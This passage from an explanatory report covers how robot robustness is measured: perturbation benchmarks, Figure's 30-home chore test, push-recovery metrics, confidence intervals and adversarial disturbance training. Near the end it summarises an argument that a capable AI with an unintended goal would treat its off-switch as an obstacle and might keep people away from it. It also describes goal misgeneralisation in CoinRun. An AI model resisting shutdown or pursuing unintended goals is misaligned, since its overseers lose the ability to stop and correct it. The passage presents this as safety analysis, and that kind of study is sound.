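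Blur had the clearest effect. As it grew stronger, the average success rate fell from 73.8% to 55.0%, then 22.5%, then zero. At the strongest level, all 59 runs that had previously succeeded failed before the first milestone.

Wang and colleagues also compare mild blur with a camera turn of up to 6°. Both lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Under blur, eight of the 22 new failures (36.4%) came before the first milestone, against four of 21 (19.0%) with the turned camera, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Recording the first milestone that a robot misses is still useful, because an engineer would fix a robot that can't find the lettuce differently from one that skips turning on the tap. However, the cause may lie earlier than the missed milestone. For example, a poor grip may only show when the lettuce falls later.

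### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Benchmarks like these can vary a simulated scene thousands of times, but real homes also differ in ways that the benchmarks' designers didn't anticipate. In September 2026, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, tested its model Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's founder announced the test (Adcock, 2026) with four hours of video and a company write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

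The robot had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. It had learned these three chores elsewhere, so "zero-shot" means that the homes and objects were new. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, explains that Figure set the test objects aside beforehand and had an AI model and then human reviewers check that none appeared in the training data for the chores. Each chore had its own version of Helix 2.5, which stayed fixed across all 30 homes.

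According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules before the test and ran the evaluations blind. The robot had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. It got no credit for partly finishing a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

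Figure compared Helix 2.5 with an otherwise identical model that had skipped the first stage of training, on a collection of human behaviour called Index. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, describes Index as video of everyday activities from a phone app and wearable cameras. Park gives the counts:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
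| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put all 13–15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts work out at 8.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring understates how well the robot performs single actions and magnifies the improvement from Index. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting them all would mean a success rate of about 94% per toy, and the 5% chance without Index would mean about 81%. Cutting the failure rate per toy from 19% to 6% would therefore make the robot eight times as likely to finish the room. The finished room is the right measure for someone who wants a tidy living room, but the rate per toy better shows how much the robot's grasping has improved.

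Rivals were unimpressed. GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), quotes Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics as saying that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding laundry, but each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argues the failures prove that this kind of imitation learning doesn't generalise at all.

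Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from the 56% alone. It depends on how often the robot finishes the same chores in homes where it trained. If it also finished about 56% there, the chores would be the problem, and the new surroundings would have made no difference. Zhao's point is harder to answer, since few people would want a home robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished. Figure itself says it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

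The homes were also less varied than you might expect from 30 homes. They were all rentals in one region, and GeekPark's writer thought they still looked like well-lit show homes. But the robot succeeded at least once in every home. It also stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed for a task, so it wasn't just replaying a fixed sequence.

### Explaining the progress

The better models of 2026 differ from the fragile ones of 2025 in several ways, and most comparisons are between models that differ in all of them. Only a few experiments isolate a single cause.

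In simulation, there is good evidence that more varied training data helps. Fei and colleagues further trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The training and the test used the same general kinds of change, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes that nobody anticipated.

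Pretraining on human behaviour has the best evidence from physical robots, because Figure compared models with the same design, training data for the chores and tests. But the comparison model started from random weights, while Figure's previous model, Helix 02, like most vision-language-action models, started from a network already trained on images and text. The experiment therefore shows that Index is far better than no pretraining, but not that video of people is better than the usual starting point or an equal amount of robot data.

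Figure also trained on one, two, four and eight times as much human data. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action, and the first three results closely predicted the fourth. The company calls this a scaling law, but it is based on only four data points and doesn't measure how often the robot finishes its chores. Small errors can compound over a long task, so the completion rate may not rise steadily as prediction error falls.

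Physical Intelligence kept a set of human recordings fixed and varied how much robot data the model had learned from beforehand. With little robot data, the model represented human and robot actions quite differently, but the two representations aligned when the robot data was large and varied. If this holds generally, human video will help most when the developer already has plenty of robot data. Figure's results, however, suggest that human video can also serve as the foundation.

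Keeping a model's general knowledge of images and language also seems to matter. Fan and colleagues trained one version of NEO-VLA further on robot actions alone and another on robot actions mixed with ordinary image-and-text exercises. On a benchmark for two-armed robots that randomises the scenes, the mixed version succeeded in 69.4% of trials and the actions-only version in 10.7%. The actions-only version could no longer write valid text, so the gap may reflect a training run that went badly wrong as well as ordinary forgetting.

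The case for world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, is much less clear. On LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos-Policy, which builds on a video-prediction model, scored 82.2%, while the older WorldVLA scored 25.0%. On the two-armed benchmark, a third model, FastWAM, succeeded in 77.8% of trials in unaltered scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones. These models differ in so many other ways that the scores do not show whether prediction helps.

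These results also don't show that larger models are more robust. OpenVLA, with seven billion parameters, scored 15.6% on LIBERO-Plus, while NEO-VLA, with two billion, scored 89.7%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 withstood changes in appearance partly because its vision network is about 36 times the size of ACT's, but π0.5 had also been trained on far more images. To separate the effects of size and training data, researchers would have to train a small and a large version of the same model on the same data, then test both with the camera moved.

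## How to judge a robustness demonstration

Many people know about robot balance from videos of robots staying on their feet after being kicked. A typical one appeared on social media on 19 November 2026. According to Virgilio's *Un robot umanoide resiste agli urti durante un test in Cina*, it shows a man in a showroom in Suzhou, China, repeatedly shoving a black-and-white humanoid and then kicking it hard. The kick throws the robot off balance, but it soon stands upright again. The video doesn't identify the model or give any measurements.

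A clip of a robot recovering from a kick is good evidence that it can survive that kick, but much weaker evidence that it would survive the next one.

### What the camera leaves out

The most obvious omission is the strength of the push, although a viewer can sometimes estimate its effect by using the robot's height for scale and the frame rate for time. If the hips move 3 cm between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, just after the kicker's foot leaves the body, the robot is moving at about 0.9 m/s. For a 35 kg robot, that is an impulse of about 32 N·s. This is probably an underestimate, because the robot's feet were already resisting during the kick. The method also fails if the camera moves or someone has changed the playback speed. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) labels its robot videos as running at normal speed, which more companies could do.

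Viewers also can't tell how many attempts the video took. If a robot survives a certain kick half the time, five takes give a 97% chance of at least one good clip. If it survives only one kick in five, ten takes still give an 89% chance. Boston Dynamics published some of its failures in 2026, alongside footage of a humanoid doing a cartwheel and a backflip, according to Știrile ProTV's *Roboți umanoizi care dansează, fac roata și sar pe spate*. Footage of failures shows how a robot fails, but not how often unless the company also gives the number of takes.

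Remote operation is less of a concern in push demonstrations than in other tasks. In the earlier worked example, the gap between the toes and the capture point doubled every 0.19 s, which is about as long as a person takes to react, so an operator can't keep the robot upright by joystick. However, an operator could choose a wide, braced stance before the kick or start a get-up routine after a fall. The concern is much greater with a robot arm, because a person can fold a whole shirt by remote control.

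Finally, the robot may have had no task except staying upright. Fox News' *China's compact humanoid robot shows off balance and flips* describes a more demanding clip from the Chinese company EngineAI. Someone shoves its PM01, a humanoid just under 4 feet (1.2 m) tall, while it is dancing, and it gets back into rhythm within seconds. Some viewers suspected the footage was computer-generated, which EngineAI disputed. Resuming a dance shows more than standing still does, but a dance can continue from almost anywhere on the floor. A robot carrying a box to a shelf would also have to correct for where the push had left it.

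### Putting pushes on one scale

Measured pushes are easier to compare, as long as everyone uses the same quantities. The table converts several published results for humanoid robots to impulse and change in speed. One new entry comes from *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a walking policy trained for the T1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Booster Robotics.

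| Robot and test | Direction | Duration | Impulse (N·s) | Change in speed (m/s) | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORO, standing | From the front | By hand | 33 | 0.42 | Hardware | Recovered |
| TORO, stepping on the spot | 24 directions | 0.1 s | 25 | 0.32 | Simulation | Average limit |
| G1, iLQR-MPC | Forwards | 0.12 s | 29 | 0.84 | Simulation | Limit |
| G1, iLQR-MPC | Right to left | 0.12 s | 10 | 0.27 | Simulation | Limit |
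| G1, RecoverFormer | Eight directions | 0.1 s | 30 | 0.86 | Simulation | 68% recovered |
| G1, ADP | Four directions | Instant | 116 | 3.5 | Simulation | At least 80% stayed up |
| T1, Chen and colleagues | Not given | Brief impact | Up to 50 | Up to 1.7 | Hardware | Recovered; no count |

The speeds are calculated from an assumed mass of 35 kg for the G1 and about 30 kg for the T1. The exception is the ADP test, where the published figures imply a mass of 33 kg for the G1.

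The change in speed is the fairer column to compare, because TORO weighs more than twice as much as the G1. Height makes a smaller difference. With the centre of mass at 0.9 m instead of 0.7 m, the same change in speed moves the capture point about 13% further.

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other. The ADP test differs too much from the iLQR-MPC test for a direct comparison, and neither of the two hardware results has a success rate.

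Many published tests can't go in such a table. The sideways pulls on the Go2 in the RoboGauge study, for example, could have had an impulse of up to 10 N·s or up to 100 N·s, depending on whether they lasted a tenth of a second or a full second. To be comparable, a test needs to report the robot's mass, the force over time, where the push landed, and when in the stride it came. It also needs to report the number of trials and what counted as a failure, because a robot that catches itself with a hand passes some tests and fails others.

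### Booster's ball and other ways to push

Chen and colleagues tested the T1 by releasing a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m, and estimated that it transferred an impulse of up to about 50 N·s to the robot. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches the ball's momentum after a drop of 1.3 m:

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 1.3) ≈ 5.05 m/s

m × v = 10 × 5.05 ≈ 50 N·s

A ball swinging on a rope reaches the same speed at the bottom of its arc as one falling straight down from the same height, if air resistance is negligible. The drop height h must be measured from the release point to the point of impact. If the ball was released 1.3 m above the floor and hit the robot 0.7 m above the floor, it dropped only 0.6 m and had about 34 N·s of momentum.

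The estimate also assumes that the ball gives up all its momentum, which happens only if it stops dead. For a head-on collision between a ball of mass m and a free body of mass M, the impulse is

J = (1 + e) × mM/(m + M) × v

where e is 0 if the two move on together and 1 if the ball bounces off without losing energy. With a 30 kg robot, J is about 38 N·s in the first case and 76 N·s in the second. A real robot isn't a rigid block, since its torso can give way at the waist and its feet press on the floor, so the true value depends on where the ball hits. Filming the ball from the side would settle the matter, because the impulse is simply the ball's mass times its change in velocity.

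Despite these uncertainties, a ball is a much better test than a kick. Anyone can reproduce the test cheaply, and the same release height gives nearly the same blow each time. A linear impactor, which drives a ram along a straight track at a measured speed, is more precise. Engineers in other fields already use these machines for standardised impact tests, and researchers have tried a pneumatic one on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The International Organization for Standardization has also worked on ISO 25785-1, a set of safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Buyers would benefit from both safety requirements and comparable push scores, which serve different purposes.

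### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a robot survives 18 of 20 identical pushes. The observed rate is 90%, but a somewhat worse or better robot could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a robot stays upright in 18 out of 20 pushes, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the robot could fall anywhere from about once in 30 pushes to nearly once in three.

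More trials narrow the range, but slowly. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses a slightly more cautious calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval. With 70 trials and a 90% success rate, the interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing it to about two percentage points on either side takes 1,030 trials.

A perfect record has an even simpler limit. If the true chance of a fall is q, the chance of no falls in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

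q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a robot takes 20 pushes without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 pushes without a fall, that upper limit is about 0.3%.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. In the sideways pulls on the Go2, the best policy survived 18 of 20 pulls and the next best survived 11. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. The gap of one pull between the third and fourth policies is no evidence that one is better than the other.

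All of these calculations treat the trials as independent. If one person shoves the same robot 20 times from the same side in one afternoon, the trials may share a fresh battery, a grippy floor and a gentle tester, so they provide less information than 20 independent trials would.

### Why random pushes miss rare failures

Even 1,000 trials without a fall are evidence of a low fall rate only for pushes chosen in the same way. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple blind walking policy for ANYmal and applied four standard kinds of random push, of up to 100 N along each axis, while the simulated robot walked on flat ground. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second network to choose pushes within the same force limit, and those pushes made the robot fall every time.

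The difference comes from timing. A push that is harmless by itself may add to the sway left by the previous one, as when someone pushes a swing in rhythm. Random pushes mostly cancel out. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed in the right one of eight directions seven times in a row. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in two million tries.

The attacking network, or adversary, receives the same sensor readings as the walking policy and learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each time step is roughly

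−1 (while the robot is still up) + a × tilt + b × (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c × excess torque

where ω_x and ω_y are the rates at which the body rolls and pitches, and excess torque is the amount by which the motors exceed their limits. The last three terms tell the adversary when it is getting close, long before it causes a fall. Simply rewarding it for lowering the robot's own reward didn't work, because it learned to make the robot walk badly instead of knocking it over. Shi and colleagues also penalised large weights in the adversary's network, so that its output changed smoothly. Otherwise, it tended to flip between the two extremes, which real disturbances seldom do.

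The researchers next attacked a much stronger policy, the ETH Zurich one that had controlled ANYmal on an hour-long hike in the Alps. This adversary could change the speed command by up to 0.5 m/s, distort the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3°, and push each foot with up to 15 N. No single kind of interference made the robot fall, but any two together did. On simulated stairs, the adversary learned to turn the robot at the edge before toppling it.

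In the hardware test, the researchers used only false commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the simulated pushes accurately. As in simulation, the real robot lost its balance when the errors reached 3° but not at 2°. The researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. Motion-capture cameras had measured errors of nearly 3° while the robot walked indoors on flat ground, so errors of that size are realistic. The experiment shows that a dangerous sequence exists within realistic limits, but not how often a robot would encounter one.

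People were poor at finding such sequences. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simpler policy with joysticks. Only three succeeded, and their average times ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes a second, with no access to the joint readings, took 1.4 seconds. A visitor's failure to kick over a robot in a showroom is therefore weak evidence that the robot is robust.

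The adversary is also useful for training. The researchers retrained the stronger policy with a 5% chance of facing the adversary in place of ordinary random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot. The retrained policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before. It also coped better on a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

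The retrained policy may still have weaknesses. In an earlier test, the team trained the simple policy against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways beat it again, mostly by pushing in the other direction. A search that finds no successful attack is evidence only about the kinds of attack it covered, and each search tends to settle on a single strategy. A paper published a year later, on the adversarial training of the G1 humanoid described earlier, extended the approach to terrain maps and motor torques.

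### PhAIL and the problem of ranking

Studies of robot arms have a similar measurement problem, because they often compare policies on very few trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers on real-robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the papers reported confidence intervals or tests that compared policies under matched conditions.

His own benchmark, the Physical AI Leaderboard, runs on one real arm at Positronic Robotics. The arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. In the version published in May 2026, four policies learned the task from the same 449 demonstrations. A program chose at random which policy ran next. The operator didn't know which policy was running and could intervene only with a safety stop. Positronic publishes video and sensor data for every run, so outsiders can check for discarded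 runs.

The main measurement is the time T that the arm needs to move one item. Instead of a single success rate, PhAIL plots a curve

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

which gives the share of items moved within t seconds. An item that the arm drops out of reach counts as T = ∞, so it lowers the curve permanently. The height at which the curve levels off shows how reliable the policy is, and how quickly it rises shows how fast it is.

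Some of the results follow. The average time counts at most 240 s for any item, which is also the value for one that the arm loses:

| Controller | Average time per item (s) | Speed relative to a person (%) | Runs ended by a safety stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using remote control | 10.5 | 100 | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 | 13.8 | 4.2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| ACT | 100.9 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
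| SmolVLA | 165.8 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

The human baseline comes from 396 runs in which a person steered the same arm. This isolates the policy fairly, since the person had to use the same slow gripper. But it overstates how well the robots would compare with the workers they might replace, who would use their hands. That may be why Positronic's slides for *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) put the best model at only 5% of human throughput.

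ACT had three safety stops in 151 runs, while the two leaders each had seven in 165, so ACT's lower rate could well be chance. The speed difference between π0.5 and GR00T is also too small to be meaningful.

Which model comes out best depends on how one summarises the curves. GR00T moves the most items within 30 seconds (51%) and has the lowest average time. If each object type counts equally, π0.5 is slightly ahead of the other models in performance relative to the person. ACT is sometimes very quick, so it leads on how often the robot would beat the person to a single item. A company that claims to have the best model can often choose the measure after seeing the results.

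Arkhangelskiy recommends comparing whole curves, using the largest vertical gap between them as the test statistic. On his data, this test distinguished GR00T from ACT with 25 runs per object. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in ordinary success rates would take 600 to 1,500 matched pairs of runs. The advantage depends on how the curves differ, so other tasks may need more runs.

Small details of the set-up affected scores as much as the choice of policy did. Moving the camera and bin from the same side to opposite sides changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between models ranked next to each other. If two laboratories each test one policy and compare scores, the difference may therefore come from their set-ups. This is also a reason not to rank Figure's 30-home results against another company's laundry tests.

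PhAIL measures reliability in ordinary work, which includes the arm's own slips. Nobody pushes the arm or takes a spoon away during the test, so a high score would not show that a policy can handle such disturbances.

### Simulated and physical tests

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. On NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard, Runway's Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 simulated trials (46.2%) and the rival model FLUX 3 Action in 515 (42.9%). Even with this many trials, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. A simulator can also repeat exactly the same starting position for each model, which is almost impossible with real objects.

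A simulated test can give a very precise result that may still be wrong about the real world. NVIDIA points out that most benchmarks train and test a policy on images from the same simulator, so a policy can score well by using the shortcuts described earlier. Benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks also stop distinguishing between models once most models score above 90%.

A benchmark's ranking also depends on its mix of tasks. RoboDojo, another benchmark, averages results from 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly came first, ahead of specialised robot models. GPT-6 Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, so a couple more precision tasks might have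 changed the winner.

Developers can check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between tests inside the company's video-based world model and real results. The correlation in the Colosseum V2 experiment described earlier was about 0.7, though that study compared one policy under different conditions. A high correlation means that the simulator ranks the policies in mostly the right order, but its success rates can still be wrong. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would have a perfect correlation. Including one or two very bad policies also makes a high correlation easier to reach.

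Physical tests avoid the simulator's errors, but they measure the whole system, not only the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by the group Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The same AI model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with improved software, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 minutes.

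A sensible way to test balance is to search for failures in simulation, where falls do no damage, and then reproduce a sample of the worst ones on hardware. Shi and colleagues did this, and their simulation and hardware results agreed at both 2° and 3°, which supports their simulator more strongly than a general claim of realism would.

### Falls and interventions per hour

Someone who wants to use a robot needs to know how often it will fall or need help in an ordinary week. Companies publish far more video clips than figures of this kind. Deployment numbers are a poor substitute. They are weak evidence of how well a learned policy copes with surprises, because most industrial robots follow scripted routines or have a person controlling them, according to Epoch AI.

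PhAIL comes closer, although it is still a laboratory test. According to the April 2026 slides for *Nebius Build Berlin*, the best model runs for about four minutes between human assists. That is about 15 assists an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour shift, so one worker could not look after many such arms.

Ordinary use also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. Understanding Robots recounts that a robot from Fauna Robotics could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a very high-friction, textured carpet. The company then bought a lot of carpets to practise on. Some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Even carefully measured push tests would probably not have revealed either fault.

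The 3/n rule works for hours as well as trials, if falls happen independently and at a steady rate. After t hours without a fall, the true rate could be as high as about 3/t per hour. ANYmal completed four hour-long competition missions without a failure, but if they amount to four hours of walking, that record is compatible with a fall every 80 minutes. To support a claim of less than one fall per 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without a fall. Ten robots could collect those hours in a few months of daytime work, but the hours would support the claim only if the robots walked on floors like the customer's.

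## From resisting a push to pursuing a goal

A robot may walk for 3,000 hours without falling and still never deliver a parcel to the right room. Delivery takes more than restoring balance, since a push is only one of the things that can prevent it. Some people expect robots that adapt well to pushes and damage to become good at reaching goals too, while others think the two abilities have little to do with each other.

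### A small target and a wide basin

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition that covers both cases. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if someone nudges it. The definition excludes a satellite, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it stays there.

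The definition doesn't mention intentions. It applies to the whole system, so Flint considers the ball and the valley together. Flint acknowledges that this is close to what mathematicians already call a dynamical system with an attractor, but the essay adds ways to compare such systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would send the system to a different target. A programmer might retarget a robot that carries a vase to a shelf by changing a few numbers in its memory, whereas retargeting the ball would require reshaping the valley.

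A barrier across the slope would stop the ball on its way down. A capable robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over, so the valley, ball and robot together can withstand a disturbance that the valley and ball alone cannot. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, since one flipped bit in its code could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

*Defining optimization* raises two problems with definitions of this kind. Simple attractors count as optimisation although nobody finds them impressive, and an observer can always declare that whatever happened was the target. In robot trials, the tester can manage the second problem by naming the target beforehand. Another criticism is that Flint's definition leaves out learning. Unlike a ball, an agent in the usual sense can steer many different worlds towards its target without knowing beforehand which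 one it is in.

### Another route and another means

A standing robot fits Flint's definition well. Its target states are those where it is at rest with its capture point inside its feet, and its basin is the range of pushes it can recover from.

A walking robot is a less obvious case. Most of the walking policies in this report follow a commanded velocity, so after a push the robot returns to the right speed but not to its old path. Suppose a shove turns the robot by 10° and the policy regulates only how fast it turns. Ten metres later, the robot is 1.7 m off course, even though it is walking at the commanded velocity. Its position behaves like the satellite's. A navigation program or a person with a joystick has to compare where the robot is with where it should be.

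The simplest navigation program always steers straight at the destination. This corrects the 10° error but fails at a wall, because every way round the wall first takes the robot further from its destination. A route planner measures progress differently. It divides the map into squares and gives each square s a value V(s), the length of the shortest open route from there to the goal:

V(s) = min over s′ of [c(s, s′) + V(s′)], with V(goal) = 0

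Here s′ stands for the neighbouring squares and c for the cost of moving to one of them. The robot always moves to the neighbour that gives the minimum. If its sensors detect a blocked passage, the program sets that passage's cost to infinity and recalculates V.

For example, a robot 2 m from a door finds the corridor blocked, and the only other route is 25 m long. V jumps from 2 to 25, and the robot turns round and walks away from the door. V then falls with every step, like a Lyapunov function, except that the planner can build a new V whenever the map changes.

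If every route is closed, V is infinite and the planner can't find a path. The robot then has to do something else, such as press the button that opens the door, ask a person for help or hand the parcel to someone on the other side. Its target now has to be "the parcel is in room 12" rather than a place for the robot to stand. It also needs some knowledge of what buttons and people do, and a balance policy or a map of open squares doesn't contain that knowledge.

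All of these count as optimising systems, but strength against one kind of disturbance implies little about strength against others. A wheeled cart with a good map can find another route when its path is blocked, but it barely has to balance. The systems also differ in the targets they can accept. A typical walking policy accepts only velocities, a route planner accepts any place on its map, and a robot that follows spoken instructions can in principle accept any outcome it can recognise.

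### Why hard tasks might require something like wanting

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that a system that reliably finishes long tasks in the real world must keep finding new means to the same target. Such tasks keep running into surprises, and a system that switched targets after each one would rarely finish. Soares calls this persistence "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. The term describes what the system does, applies in degrees, and implies nothing about feelings.

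Soares also claims, with less supporting argument, that the target need not be the one the trainers intended. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but humans ended up pursuing food, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. If a very capable AI system also ended up with an unintended target, an attempt to switch it off would be one more obstacle to get around.

The first claim is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. But it leaves open how many kinds of obstacle a system must overcome to be useful. A delivery robot could find its way past chairs, locked doors and broken lifts and still halt whenever someone presses its stop button. Soares worries that a general skill at removing obstacles would not by itself include an exception for the button, so people have to build the exception in and make it last. In today's robots this is fairly easy,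 because a switch that cuts power to the motors works whatever the planner has computed. It would be harder with a system that could anticipate the switch and keep people away from it.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

A well-known thought experiment challenges the practice of inferring goals from behaviour. A robot scans its surroundings and fires a laser at anything blue, so it seems to be trying to rid the world of blue. When someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot starts shooting yellow things, leaves blue ones alone and doesn't try to remove the lens. On this view, the robot was only ever following a rule to fire at whatever looks blue through its camera, and had no goal of eliminating blue.

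One reply from control theory is that the robot does have a goal, but a smaller one, which is to keep the amount of blue in its camera image at zero. Similarly, if someone holds a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, the room gets cold, but the thermostat is still regulating the temperature at the sensor. A balancing robot on an accelerating train likewise corrects a lean that doesn't exist. A feedback controller holds its own estimate steady, and that estimate may differ from the quantity its designers care about.

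Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the question into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a decision is goal-directed towards some aim to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this aim" predicts it well. For a single choice among n options, the calculation goes roughly as follows. Let U(a) be how well option a serves the proposed aim, and assume that the system picks a with probability

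P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β it is almost always the best one. The score uses the β that best fits the observed behaviour, and measures how much better the hypothesis predicts it than blind guessing does:

G = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(a) + log₂ n]

If a robot at a junction with one open corridor and one blocked corridor always chooses the open one, G is 1 bit. If it chooses the open one nine times in ten, G is 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, G is zero. G is always measured for a particular U, so a robot shoved in a corridor could score highly for staying upright and zero for reaching the door.

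Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of this kind is objective. One problem they raise is that goals come in many near-identical versions. If a mouse runs towards cheese, its goal might be cheese, this piece of cheese or cheese right now. Similarly, "deliver the parcel" and "go where parcels usually go" predict the same movements on most days. Another problem is other agents. When two mice each react to what the other does, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which makes it harder to measure a robot in a crowd.

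Measures like this can also fail to distinguish a robot that isn't trying to reach a goal from one that can't reach it. A robot whose motors are too weak to climb the stairs looks the same as one that isn't trying to climb them. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities.

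Looking inside the system may not solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only their raw weights, not their activity during a task.

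Probably nobody can list a robot's goals without first choosing how to describe them, but for most practical purposes an engineer only has to choose between a few named candidates. If the parcel room moves to another floor, a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels will go to the new room, while one whose goal is to reach the usual place will go to the old one. Two observers are unlikely to disagree about which robot is which.

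### When the skill survives and the goal doesn't

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022, using the video game CoinRun. A character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin, which earns the network controlling it a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it. The character still jumped gaps and avoided monsters, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

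In training, getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward, so the system could not learn from the data which goal was intended. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. If the character had fallen into the first pit, that would have been an ordinary loss of skill, which is easier to notice and usually does less harm.

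Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is domain randomisation applied to the goal instead of the friction, and it has the same weakness, since engineers must think of the right thing to vary. The experiment used a small network in a simple game, so it shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often in current robots. The arm that reached for the soup when told to pick up the tomato sauce is a similar case from recent robotics.

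Push tests can't detect that a robot is heading in the wrong direction, because it may still get up after every shove and carry on. A robot with better balance will go further in that direction.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models have roughly the opposite profile to a walking policy. They can discuss destinations, obstacles and alternatives at length, but nobody trained them to move a leg. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested what happens when such models control robots. The study comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and also covers models from OpenAI, Google and others. The models controlled the robots in four ways:

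- **Directly:** the model chooses the motor torques or the gripper's movement at every step.
- **By writing code:** it writes a Python program that then controls the robot by itself.
- **By training:** it designs the reward and the network for reinforcement learning, then deploys the result.
- **By supervising:** it gives commands to a policy that somebody has already trained.

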